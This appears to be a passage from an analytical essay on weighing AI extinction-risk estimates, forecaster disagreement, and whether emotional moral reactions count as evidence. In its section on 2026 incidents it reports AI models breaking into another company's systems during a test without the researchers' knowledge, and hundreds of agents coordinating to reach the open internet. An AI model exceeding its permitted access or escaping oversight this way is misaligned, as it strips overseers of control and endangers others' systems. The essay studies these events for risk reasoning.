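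The average of 3.66 works as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Karnofsky wants people to shrink rough estimates of an action's value towards a prior in the same way, and to shrink rougher estimates further. In his model, both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves. Suppose experience suggests that actions of a certain kind are worth about 0, give or take 1, and someone estimates that a new one is worth 10. If the estimate's typical error is 1, it gets the same weight as the prior, and the adjusted value is 5. If the typical error is 10, the adjusted value is 10 / (10² + 1), or about 0.1.

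When the error is as large as the claim, a larger claim ends up with a lower value. A claim of 100 with a typical error of 100 shrinks to about 0.01. Karnofsky regards this as a good result because it protects people from anyone who invents enormous stakes. But it depends heavily on the bell curve, and using that curve means assuming from the start that an action worth 100 practically never occurs. This may be about right for ordinary charities. Someone who thinks that a few actions matter a thousand times more than the rest should use a different curve and shrink large claims less.

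Human extinction has no average like the one the beer website can calculate. Karnofsky admits that priors are hard to justify and that people often disagree about them without noticing. Shrinking an estimate toward a prior can also make a risk look larger. In the formula for model error, the risk given a flaw acts as the prior, and it raised the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who discounts a speculative 10% risk from AI to almost nothing has chosen a prior close to zero, and should defend that choice as carefully as others must defend the 10%.

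### How far apart the forecasters are

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the typical expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 1%. They disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at about 3%, roughly eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

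The participants exchanged arguments for months, and the organisers paid them for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, the first estimate would imply 1.6 billion expected deaths and the second fewer than 10 million.

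Past accuracy hardly helps to decide between the superforecasters and the experts. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. This is only a modest reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of danger, because a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it will kill everyone. Across the whole tournament, participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly.

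The format of the question may matter even more. The institute also surveyed the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about these numbers, but the tournament had not tested this.

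The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures concern a different event, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The institute asked its panel of AI experts about this in May and June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers separately for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. The institute put a similar question to four leading AI models in September for *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

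| Typical estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Much of the risk in these answers depends on how fast AI improves, so two people who give different figures may agree about the danger of very capable AI and disagree only about when it will arrive. The figures also depend on how the event is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes another study, in which a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which would be terrible but very far from extinction.

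A single survey can give more than one probability to use in a calculation. In 2023, researchers asked AI scientists how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Multiplying by the mean gives more than three times as many expected deaths as multiplying by the median.

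AI models agree with each other much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the same question and found a median of 10%, with nine in ten estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates are not independent. The models learned from much of the same writing, which probably included the human estimates, so they may well share mistakes.

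### Should governments use these numbers at all?

In September 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on numbers like this. When they republished it as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that the main effect of such figures is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

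Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species are poor guides to whether people will build an AI system more capable than themselves or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but AI has no such theory, so only personal judgement is left. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private decision makers using the forecasts, but they think governments need something better, because a government has to justify its policies to the people they burden, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly.

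They are right that a number has no authority just because it is a number, but it doesn't follow that a government can avoid relying on some estimate of the danger. If it refuses to act until it has a reliable probability, it has in practice chosen to let development continue. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this reply using the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers didn't have a large set of trials to draw on either when they warned against the 1986 launch that killed its crew. Risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed estimates because doing nothing also carries risks.

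Aryeh Englander raised a related problem in a comment on the original essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. Narayanan and Kapoor had also claimed that restrictive policies were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He concluded only that uncertainty doesn't settle the matter for either side, not that governments should restrict AI.

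The two positions are closer than they look, because a decision often doesn't require a precise probability. Suppose a safety measure has so few drawbacks that it is worth taking if the risk is above 0.01%. The groups who put the risk at 20% and at 0.12% should both support it, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If another measure has such serious drawbacks that it is worth taking only above 5%, the decision depends on which group is right, and averaging their estimates would hide that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for measures of this kind, which impose heavy burdens on people who may reasonably reject the estimate.

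### What the incidents of 2026 add

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test, its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without the researchers' knowledge. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article adds that, according to OpenAI and the research group METR, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

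These incidents show that AI systems can break out of their tests, which a sceptic could previously have called only a theory. But extinction would require several further steps, and the incidents are evidence mainly about the early ones. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI systems would seriously escape human control, a 10% chance that people would then fail to regain it, and a 50% chance that this failure would end in extinction. Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance of extinction. If the incidents led them to double the first figure to 40%, the chance of extinction would rise to 2%. Even if they became certain of an escape, it would rise only to 5%, unless they also learned something about the later steps. They may also learn a little about those steps from the incidents, since the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in while it was going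 on.

The incidents, like the engineer's unease, should raise the first figure only if they are more likely when AI is hard to control than when it is not. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of danger, because it rises when developers run more tests or disclose more of what they find. The institute's forecasts can't isolate the effect of the incidents either. Its expert panel answered before July and the AI models answered in September, so the models' higher figures for 2050 might reflect the incidents or just a difference between how experts and AI models forecast.

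Ord and colleagues point out that we can test a theory against the smaller disasters it predicts. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Whether such events come much sooner or later than expected will be useful evidence about how well the forecasters understand AI, years before anyone could learn whether they were right about extinction.

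### Signs that a number is too weak to multiply

A risk estimate is too weak to use in a calculation if it is far smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, and nobody has estimated the risk if the argument is wrong. The collider estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ fails for this reason. Multiplying it by eight billion lives gives an expected loss of practically zero, but that leaves out the risk if the physicists made a mistake.

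Before using a probability in a calculation, a judge should be able to say what event it refers to, by what year, and under what conditions. A "10% risk from AI" might refer to extinction this century, the death of a tenth of humanity, or $100 billion in losses by 2030, and the expected number of deaths would be different for each. It also helps to ask the forecaster for the same estimate as odds, because a forecaster whose answer changes from 1% to 1 in a million doesn't yet have an estimate.

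A probability is also suspect if someone picked it from a wide range because it was the highest or lowest figure, or if nobody can say what evidence would change it. The judge can still repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest figures that informed people defend. If both lead to the same decision, the weakness of the original figure doesn't affect it. Otherwise, the calculation hasn't settled the decision, and reporting its result to two decimal places would make a guess seem precise.

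## Deciding whether an emotional moral judgement is evidence

Suppose a company estimates that its next AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most diseases. Many people would feel horror that anyone was weighing one against the other, and would say it was wrong to go ahead whatever the calculation showed. Someone using the outcomes-only method would tell them to disregard their horror, which is good advice only if the horror is not evidence that going ahead is wrong.

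An engineer can check her unease about designs against a list of designs that failed. Nobody has a similar list of wrong acts, because people decide what is wrong partly by consulting their emotional reactions. Critics of emotional moral judgements therefore ask what causes those judgements.

### Discrediting a judgement by its cause

A debunking argument is meant to show that a judgement deserves little trust because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The premises are that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and that this process does not track the truth. If both are correct, the belief is unjustified.

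If we know that a wine critic gives high marks to any expensive bottle, we can learn nothing about the taste from his marks that we couldn't learn from the price. We have lost a reason to think the wine is good, but we have no new reason to think it is bad. And if expensive wines do tend to taste better, his marks are still some evidence of quality, even though his method is disreputable. Similarly, to debunk an emotional moral judgement, someone has to show that its cause would have produced the same judgement whether or not it was true, not just that the cause is embarrassing.

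### From runaway trolleys to moral theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known debunking argument against emotional moral judgements. It begins with a puzzle about two versions of the trolley problem. In the usual version, someone can divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Hauser and colleagues (2007) put such cases to about 5,000 people online for *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. Some 85% said it was permissible for a passenger on the trolley to turn it, but only 12% said it was permissible for a bystander to push the stranger, although each act kills one person and saves five.

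Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, explains such differences by comparing the moral brain to a camera. Its automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible, and its manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slow but can deal with anything. On this account, the thought of shoving a man to his death sets off an emotional alarm. The thought of diverting a trolley hardly does, so people decide that case by counting lives.

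Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, sets out the argument that Greene builds on this theory. It has three premises:

- when we face an unfamiliar problem, we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotional responses;
- many important moral problems are unfamiliar;
- emotional responses produce the judgements typical of deontology, the family of theories based on duties and rights, while conscious reasoning produces the judgements typical of consequentialism.

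Greene concludes that we should generally trust consequentialist judgements more than deontological ones on unfamiliar moral problems. He doesn't rule out deontological judgements, and he thinks that good moral judgement needs both automatic emotional responses and deliberate reasoning.

Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could only kill each other at close quarters, so humans could evolve a strong emotional resistance to hitting and shoving people, but not to killing them by flipping a switch. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

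### What the experiments found

Greene and his colleagues scanned two groups of nine people in 2001 while they answered 60 dilemmas. The dilemmas that involved harming someone up close produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. In a larger study in 2004, people who approved of such a harm in the hardest cases showed more activity in areas associated with reasoning. In 2008, the team gave people a distracting task at the same time as the dilemmas. The task slowed only the answers that favoured saving the greater number, as the team's theory predicts, but it didn't make those answers less common.

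In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the same region that was damaged in Damasio's patients. They compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. In 13 scenarios, a personal act of harm would serve the greater good and healthy people disagreed about it. The patients approved of the harm much more often than either comparison group. In eight other scenarios, such as a teenager killing her unwanted baby, they rejected the harm just as the comparison groups did, so they had not lost their moral sense altogether. The result fits the idea that emotion normally stops people from approving of the push, although six patients is a very small group.

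Later work has weakened the link between reasoning and counting lives. In most of these dilemmas, the answer that saved more people felt wrong. *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* (Kahane and colleagues, 2012) added cases in which the strict duty felt wrong, such as refusing to tell a lie that would spare someone harm. Much of the difference in brain activity was then associated with whether an answer was counterintuitive rather than whether it counted outcomes. Greene and two colleagues replied in 2014 with an experiment in which the new dilemmas did not reverse the link between reflection and outcome-based answers, so the two teams still disagree.

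In *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) tested whether reasoning has to overcome an emotional first response before people favour saving the greater number. They had people answer a dilemma quickly while holding a pattern in memory, then think for as long as they liked and answer again. If reasoning does have to overcome that response, people who end up favouring the greater number should often start by rejecting it. But in the large majority of cases they had favoured it from the start, so for many people counting lives is a gut reaction too.

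Approving of the push is also a poor sign that someone cares equally about everybody. In another set of studies (2015), Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved were no more willing to make sacrifices for distant strangers, and tended to be more tolerant of selfishness. Some may have approved because they counted lives carefully, and others because killing bothered them less.

Greene's third premise may still hold as a rough tendency, but a judge can't use it to work out which of two particular answers came from reasoning. Someone would need to know that before using the premise to dismiss an opponent.

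### Do the brain scans matter?

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, doubts that the experiments would matter to ethics even if they had come out perfectly. He argues that if Greene and Singer infer that a judgement is unreliable directly from the fact that it comes from emotional parts of the brain, the inference is a bad one. If they say instead that the judgement responds to something morally irrelevant, he argues, they are relying on a moral intuition about what is relevant and could leave out the neuroscience.

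For example, in Greene's own 2009 study, 31% of people approved of pushing the stranger, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. It is hard to believe that using muscle makes a moral difference, so many of those who rejected the push were probably responding to something irrelevant. This is a good argument, and it relies on a survey and a moral premise rather than brain scans. However, more than a third of people still objected to the trapdoor, and the result doesn't count against their view that it is wrong to use a man to stop the trolley.

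Greene can fairly reply that people often don't know what their judgements respond to, and that scientific studies can reveal it. A study showing that jurors punish black defendants more harshly would matter a great deal, even though explaining why requires a moral premise. Berker's objection allows for such studies. A judge needs to find out which features of a case an emotion responds to, because the emotion's location in the brain doesn't settle whether it is right.

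Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, still holds that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. His argument about unfamiliar problems doesn't require deciding which features are irrelevant. Dale quotes his reasoning that automatic responses need information to work well, and that this information can come only from genes, culture or personal experience. People fear snakes because of natural selection, guns because others have taught them to, and hot stoves because they have touched one. If none of these sources has prepared someone for a problem, their gut reaction can be right only by luck.

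Dale objects that Greene never says how much experience makes a problem familiar. Greene counts a learner's first drive as unfamiliar, yet the learner has inherited good hand-eye coordination and has spent years as a passenger. Greene also calls global poverty unfamiliar, while calling poverty itself age-old. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept of unfamiliarity. That goes further than his examples require, because a vague concept can still sort the clear cases. A worse difficulty is that if a problem counts as familiar when our automatic responses deal with it adequately, we have to know the right answer before we can classify it.

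### Extinction is unfamiliar to calculation too

Extinction is an especially clear case for Greene's argument, because neither genes, culture nor personal experience has prepared anyone for it. His argument gives equally good reason to distrust raw dread and the absence of dread as measures of how bad extinction would be.

But people have no experience of calculating about extinction either. Conscious reasoning has one advantage over an emotional reaction, which is that others can check its steps for mistakes. They can't check the inputs in the same way. Informed people disagree by a factor of more than 100 about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and any figure for the loss depends on moral intuitions about a case that no one has faced. An error in either figure will carry through to the answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

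Greene's argument supports thinking slowly more strongly than it supports consequentialism. Kant reached his strict duties through a great deal of conscious reasoning. Someone who multiplies deaths by probabilities out of habit, without ever asking whether that suits the problem, is hardly using what Greene calls manual mode, which is slow, deliberate reasoning.

The evolutionary argument may also count against reactions its users want to keep. If natural selection explains why people hate shoving, it explains equally well why they want their children and their group to survive, and so why the end of humanity horrifies them. Someone who dismisses the first reaction because of its origin needs a reason to keep the second. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek offered one in 2012, arguing that natural selection can't easily explain the principle that everyone's good matters equally, because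 selection favours people who put their relatives first. If they are right, the evolutionary argument doesn't undermine impartial concern. But the principle doesn't settle what is good for people, or how bad it is if future people never exist.

A reaction to a threat of extinction may also have familiar parts. People who are horrified by the AI company may be reacting to extinction, to AI, or to executives who gamble with other people's lives, and humans have always had to deal with reckless people. A judge can separate these causes by imagining a similar case with different details, such as a chemical plant that threatens a town of 100 people in the same way for the sake of a useful drug. If the horror stays, much of it concerns the way the company treats people, which we can judge from our plentiful experience with chemical plants. If it fades, the reaction depended on the scale of the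 loss or the strangeness of AI, and people have had no experience that could train their feelings about either.

### Emotions as a way of noticing

The philosopher Sabine Roeser thinks that Greene and Singer have misunderstood what emotions are. On her view, an emotion can be both a feeling and a judgement. Guilt, for example, involves a painful feeling and the belief that one has done something wrong. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, Roeser argues that fear, sympathy and compassion help people grasp moral features of a risk that a calculation leaves out. A resident's indignation at a dangerous factory might contain the judgement that someone else gets all the benefits.

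Roeser draws on research by Paul Slovic and his colleagues on how the public thinks about risk. They found that ordinary people came close to experts when estimating how many deaths a technology caused each year, but differed widely from them when judging how risky it was. Most experts took "risk" to mean yearly deaths. The public also considered other things, and Slovic's team eventually listed 18 of them, including whether people had chosen the risk and whether it could cause one great disaster. Roeser points out that philosophers defend many of the same considerations. She infers that ordinary people notice them because they respond emotionally, though Slovic's finding alone doesn't show that emotion is the reason.

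Roeser accepts that duty-based judgements involve emotion, and takes this as a sign of what cost-benefit analysis misses. She also appeals to Damasio's patients, who could still state that lying and stealing were wrong but treated the people around them badly. Koenigs and colleagues studied patients with damage to the same region. When these patients approve of pushing the stranger, a follower of Greene can say that they are free of a misleading emotional response, while a follower of Roeser can say that they partly fail to see what is wrong with the push. To choose between these readings, we would first need to know whether pushing the stranger is wrong, much as Berker's objection would lead us to expect.

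Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead. She singles out fear and disgust, which can reveal a moral concern or merely express a phobia or a stereotype. Part of her remedy is another emotion, sympathy, which people can use to take up someone else's point of view. They can practise this by reading fiction.

Roeser quotes and answers several objections to this theory from the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm. Hayenhjelm finds it plausible that emotions guide us well in concrete situations we can take in at once, but she objects that decisions about risk are seldom like that, and that our reaction to an abstract case depends on how it is described. She also asks how anyone could tell a correct emotion from a mistaken one without an independent standard of right and wrong.

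Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, replies that emotions are less reliable in complex cases, but so is reasoning. Moral knowledge requires facts, logic and emotional understanding, each of which can go wrong and has its own kind of check. Since no measuring instrument can test a moral insight, she says people should compare viewpoints when they disagree, and stay humble even when they agree, because a whole group can share a mistake. She thinks there are moral truths, which serve as the standard, and that emotions are fallible attempts to grasp them.

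Her point about reasoning is fair, but appealing to moral truths doesn't help someone tell whether this particular fear reflects one. Hayenhjelm's worry about descriptions is also especially serious for extinction, because "Everyone dies instantly and without pain" and "your daughter never reaches her tenth birthday" could describe the same event but produce very different feelings.

A judge can still use a modest version of Roeser's theory, in which an emotion is a reason to investigate. If someone can trace their indignation to a concern, such as the fact that nobody asked the people at risk, the judge can assess that concern directly. If the judge also counted the strength of the indignation as a further reason, they would be counting that concern twice.

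Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent...*, extend the theory to AI. They argue that important human values grow out of human needs, and that emotions respond to those values. People need attachments to others, for instance, so they value trust and feel differently about someone who seems trustworthy than about someone who doesn't. An AI system has no such needs, so they think it can't truly reason from human values. They worry about organisations giving it decisions that require such reasoning, as in the Dutch benefits scandal, where the tax authority, using automated risk scores, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

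Danielsen and Roeser mention existential risk only in passing, but their approach could help to identify what a catastrophe would destroy. For example, AI systems might for ever keep everyone healthy and entertained and make every important decision. Someone adding up pleasure might rate this future highly, but a person who feels repelled by it may have noticed that its inhabitants have lost control of their lives. The definition of existential risk leaves room for that loss.

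### Feelings that have had training

The philosopher Peter Railton takes a position between Greene's and Roeser's in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He argues that the emotional system learns patterns from experience and adjusts its expectations when they turn out wrong, much as a skilled player's feel for a game improves. A gut reaction can therefore reflect more information than the person could put into words. But it is only as good as the experience behind it, so it deserves neither automatic trust nor the blanket suspicion that some people take from Greene.

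Moral feelings do get some feedback, mostly from other people. Someone who breaks a confidence sees the hurt it causes and loses a friend. A mediator who has settled hundreds of disputes may sense that an offer will humiliate one side before she can say why. Even the footbridge reaction may reflect this kind of learning. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016) that people put more trust in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for several, and hand over more money to them in an economic game. A person who recoils from pushing the stranger may be responding to what sort of person would do it. This doesn't prove that the push would be wrong in the case as described, where it is certain to save five people. People learn these feelings in ordinary life, where they never have that certainty.

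On Railton's view, experience has not trained our feelings about extinction itself, but it may have done a lot to train our feelings about the people running the risk. A safety inspector who has caught many companies hiding accidents may distrust an AI company's report as soon as she reads it. Her distrust is a reason to examine the report more closely.

### Each side diagnoses the other

People who disagree about AI often attribute their opponents' views to emotion. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) traces fear of AI to an evolved wariness of outsiders. The economist Robin Hanson develops the idea in *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that people distrust creatures that differ from them, which usually makes sense because strange creatures are harder to predict. He adds that natural selection also makes people favour their own descendants, even very different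 ones. But our ancestors could rarely help anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, and until recently nobody could have descendants without DNA. So people never evolved an instinct to favour AI systems, which Hanson regards as our descendants because they will inherit so much from us. People feel only the fear of strangers, which he says is "misfiring".

Like Greene, Hanson describes an old emotional reaction to a new problem. He may be right about where the fear comes from, but a reader of his post replied that people also evolved fears of predators, parasites and hostile tribes. If advanced AI systems behave like those, fear is the right response, whatever triggered it. Hanson also wrote that people strongly control and monitor AI systems, a claim that is harder to defend after the break-ins of 2026.

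Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs in three steps the charge that fear of AI is prejudice. First, worried people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think the AI systems are more likely to kill everyone or create a worthless future. Second, the AI systems are not in fact more likely to do either. Third, the extra fear must therefore be prejudice in favour of one's own group. Carlsmith points out that the conclusion depends on the second step. If AI systems really are more dangerous, fearing them more is no more prejudiced than fearing a neighbour who likes to murder people. Hanson defends the second step by arguing that companies will train AI systems to fit into human society and that humans will change too. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from fitting into the economy to sharing human values. Their disagreement at this point is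 about AI rather than anyone's emotions.

A judge can test the claim that an emotion produced someone's beliefs. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, suggests that some people recoil from the very idea of a metal mind. If that recoil produced their beliefs about AI, they should also object to silicon minds that pose no threat. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and others like him don't care what a mind is made of and are generally happy to care about the welfare of AI systems. This is evidence against that explanation in their case, though perhaps not in the wider public's.

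A diagnosis is more useful when it identifies the step in an argument that an emotion would distort. One reader of Carlsmith's essay noted that Hanson also objects to treating AI systems as a single group that would unite against humanity. People tend to see outsiders as all alike. The reader observed that clever people could in principle join forces against everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side. A worried person can therefore check whether AI systems would side with one another. The hundreds of AI agents that coordinated during the 2026 tests are some evidence that such systems can act together, although agents that cooperate on one task need not side with AI systems in general.

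Complaints about tone are weaker evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They call the framing of the subject emotional and drastic, and compare it to hype. Alarming words show that an author wants to alarm people, which he might want whether or not the danger is real. The review is more persuasive when it identifies unsupported claims, such as one paper's assumption that AI systems will develop motives once they become aware of their own mortality. A reader can reject that assumption without knowing how its author felt.

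In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accusing "doomers" of "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Häggström replies that Amodei himself predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that nobody could discuss this without sounding like science fiction. Amodei's better argument is that tidy theories about how AI will behave have often failed, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate this. Others can examine this claim because it is about a track record. Häggström asks him to say what he has learned in the laboratory and why the theories should fail in ways that favour humanity.

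Häggström himself suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by "glory and ambition" than by money. The same test applies here. Ambition could quite possibly have led Amodei to think it acceptable to press on even if it were reckless, and the prospect of profit could do the same to an investor. But the belief may also be the cause. Someone who already believes that AI can be made safe is more likely to start an AI company, just as someone who already believes that it will kill everyone is likely to become afraid. Finding that someone is both ambitious and optimistic, or both afraid and pessimistic, doesn't show which caused the other.

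Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then hears the head of the company call it safe. Out of 100 such systems, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe. If the head would call 90% of each group safe, he would say so about 18 dangerous systems and 72 safe ones. The chance of danger after hearing him is 18 out of 90, which is still 20%, so his assurance is no evidence of safety. If he would call only 45% of the dangerous systems safe, but still 90% of the safe ones, the figures are 9 and 72, and the chance falls to about 11%. His assurance is then some evidence of safety, even though ambition still biases him heavily.

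This second, less biased head would call 11 dangerous systems and 8 safe ones dangerous, so if he called this system dangerous, the chance that it is would rise to 58%. The judge should therefore give more weight to an admission that goes against the speaker's interests than to a reassurance that serves them. Häggström commends Amodei for writing openly about the risks of AI. Similarly, the judge learns little when a critic who fears all new technology condemns this system, but would learn a lot if that critic approved it. If it turns out that the critic would have condemned any system, the judge should go back to 20%, not down to zero, and then look at the critic's arguments, which may be good.

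## Valuing the loss: whose lives count

People's feelings about a loss barely change with its size, which is the best reason to keep feelings out of a valuation. In the early 1990s, economists told three groups of Americans that migratory birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked what they would pay for nets to protect them. They told the first group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, the second 20,000, and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Valuing a large harm little more than a much smaller one of the same kind is called scope insensitivity. Someone who reacted to human deaths this way would think eight billion of them hardly worse than 80 million.

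Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich found that emotion can make people less sensitive to quantity. According to *Frozen by stress*, people in their study who saw pandas presented in an emotionally vivid way offered about the same amount to save four as to save one, while people who saw dots representing the pandas offered more for four. The article also mentions an experiment in which reminders of death reduced sensitivity to quantity, so thinking about extinction might itself make it harder to judge the scale of the loss.

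### Psychic numbing

Slovic (2007), in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, describes psychic numbing, in which people who would make a great effort to rescue one victim often become indifferent when the same victim is one of many. As *The elusive power of the individual victim* summarises his explanation, people pay more attention to a single person and picture them more clearly, and this attention and imagery produce the feeling that moves people to help. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found that compassion may begin to decline with the second endangered life.

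The best-known experiments on the subject are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). In one, people received $5 for filling in an unrelated survey and could then give some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Small and colleagues also found that teaching people about this discrepancy made them less generous overall, because they gave less to the girl and no more to the millions described by statistics.

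These results have not held up well. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness*, a failed replication by Maier and colleagues in 2024. Whether people read about an identified victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and at most 0.3% allowing for the margin of error. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals for one victim and for many.

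The failures count against the claim that one victim moves people more than a crowd does. They don't show that people respond well to numbers, because donors who give the same for many victims as for one are still insensitive to scope. But giving the same amount isn't always a mistake. A donor with $5 may be able to feed only one child, however many are hungry. The responses to the bird survey are harder to excuse, since the nets would have saved all the birds.

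Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found signs of the same insensitivity about extinction. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The typical answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among the half of participants who had first answered the same question about a risk of losing everyone in a city of one million. The city question added no information about extinction, but it gave participants something to compare extinction with.

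Even 9.5% is hard to reconcile with counting lives. Someone who would give top priority to a 10% chance of losing the city is prioritizing a risk with 100,000 expected deaths. A 0.00125% chance of losing all eight billion people has the same number of expected deaths.

Lowering people's thresholds didn't change how they ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and education. Neither did 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which Coleman and colleagues gave another group. They suspect these priorities are fairly fixed. They also acknowledge that people may think relieving present suffering is more urgent than protecting the future, which would be a moral view rather than a miscalculation.

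### Parfit's comparison

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that this list runs from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger or smaller than the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone.

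With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million. If only these deaths matter, the gap between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the gap between the 99% war and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the first gap was larger, and he thought they were wrong. The survivors of the 99% war could eventually rebuild, whereas killing everyone would end human history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

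Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a set of studies with about 2,500 people. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of 99%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying was larger or smaller than the gap between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they said the second gap was larger. They also tried four other versions of the question, and later put two of the versions to people who considered existential risk the most important cause.

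| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
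| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

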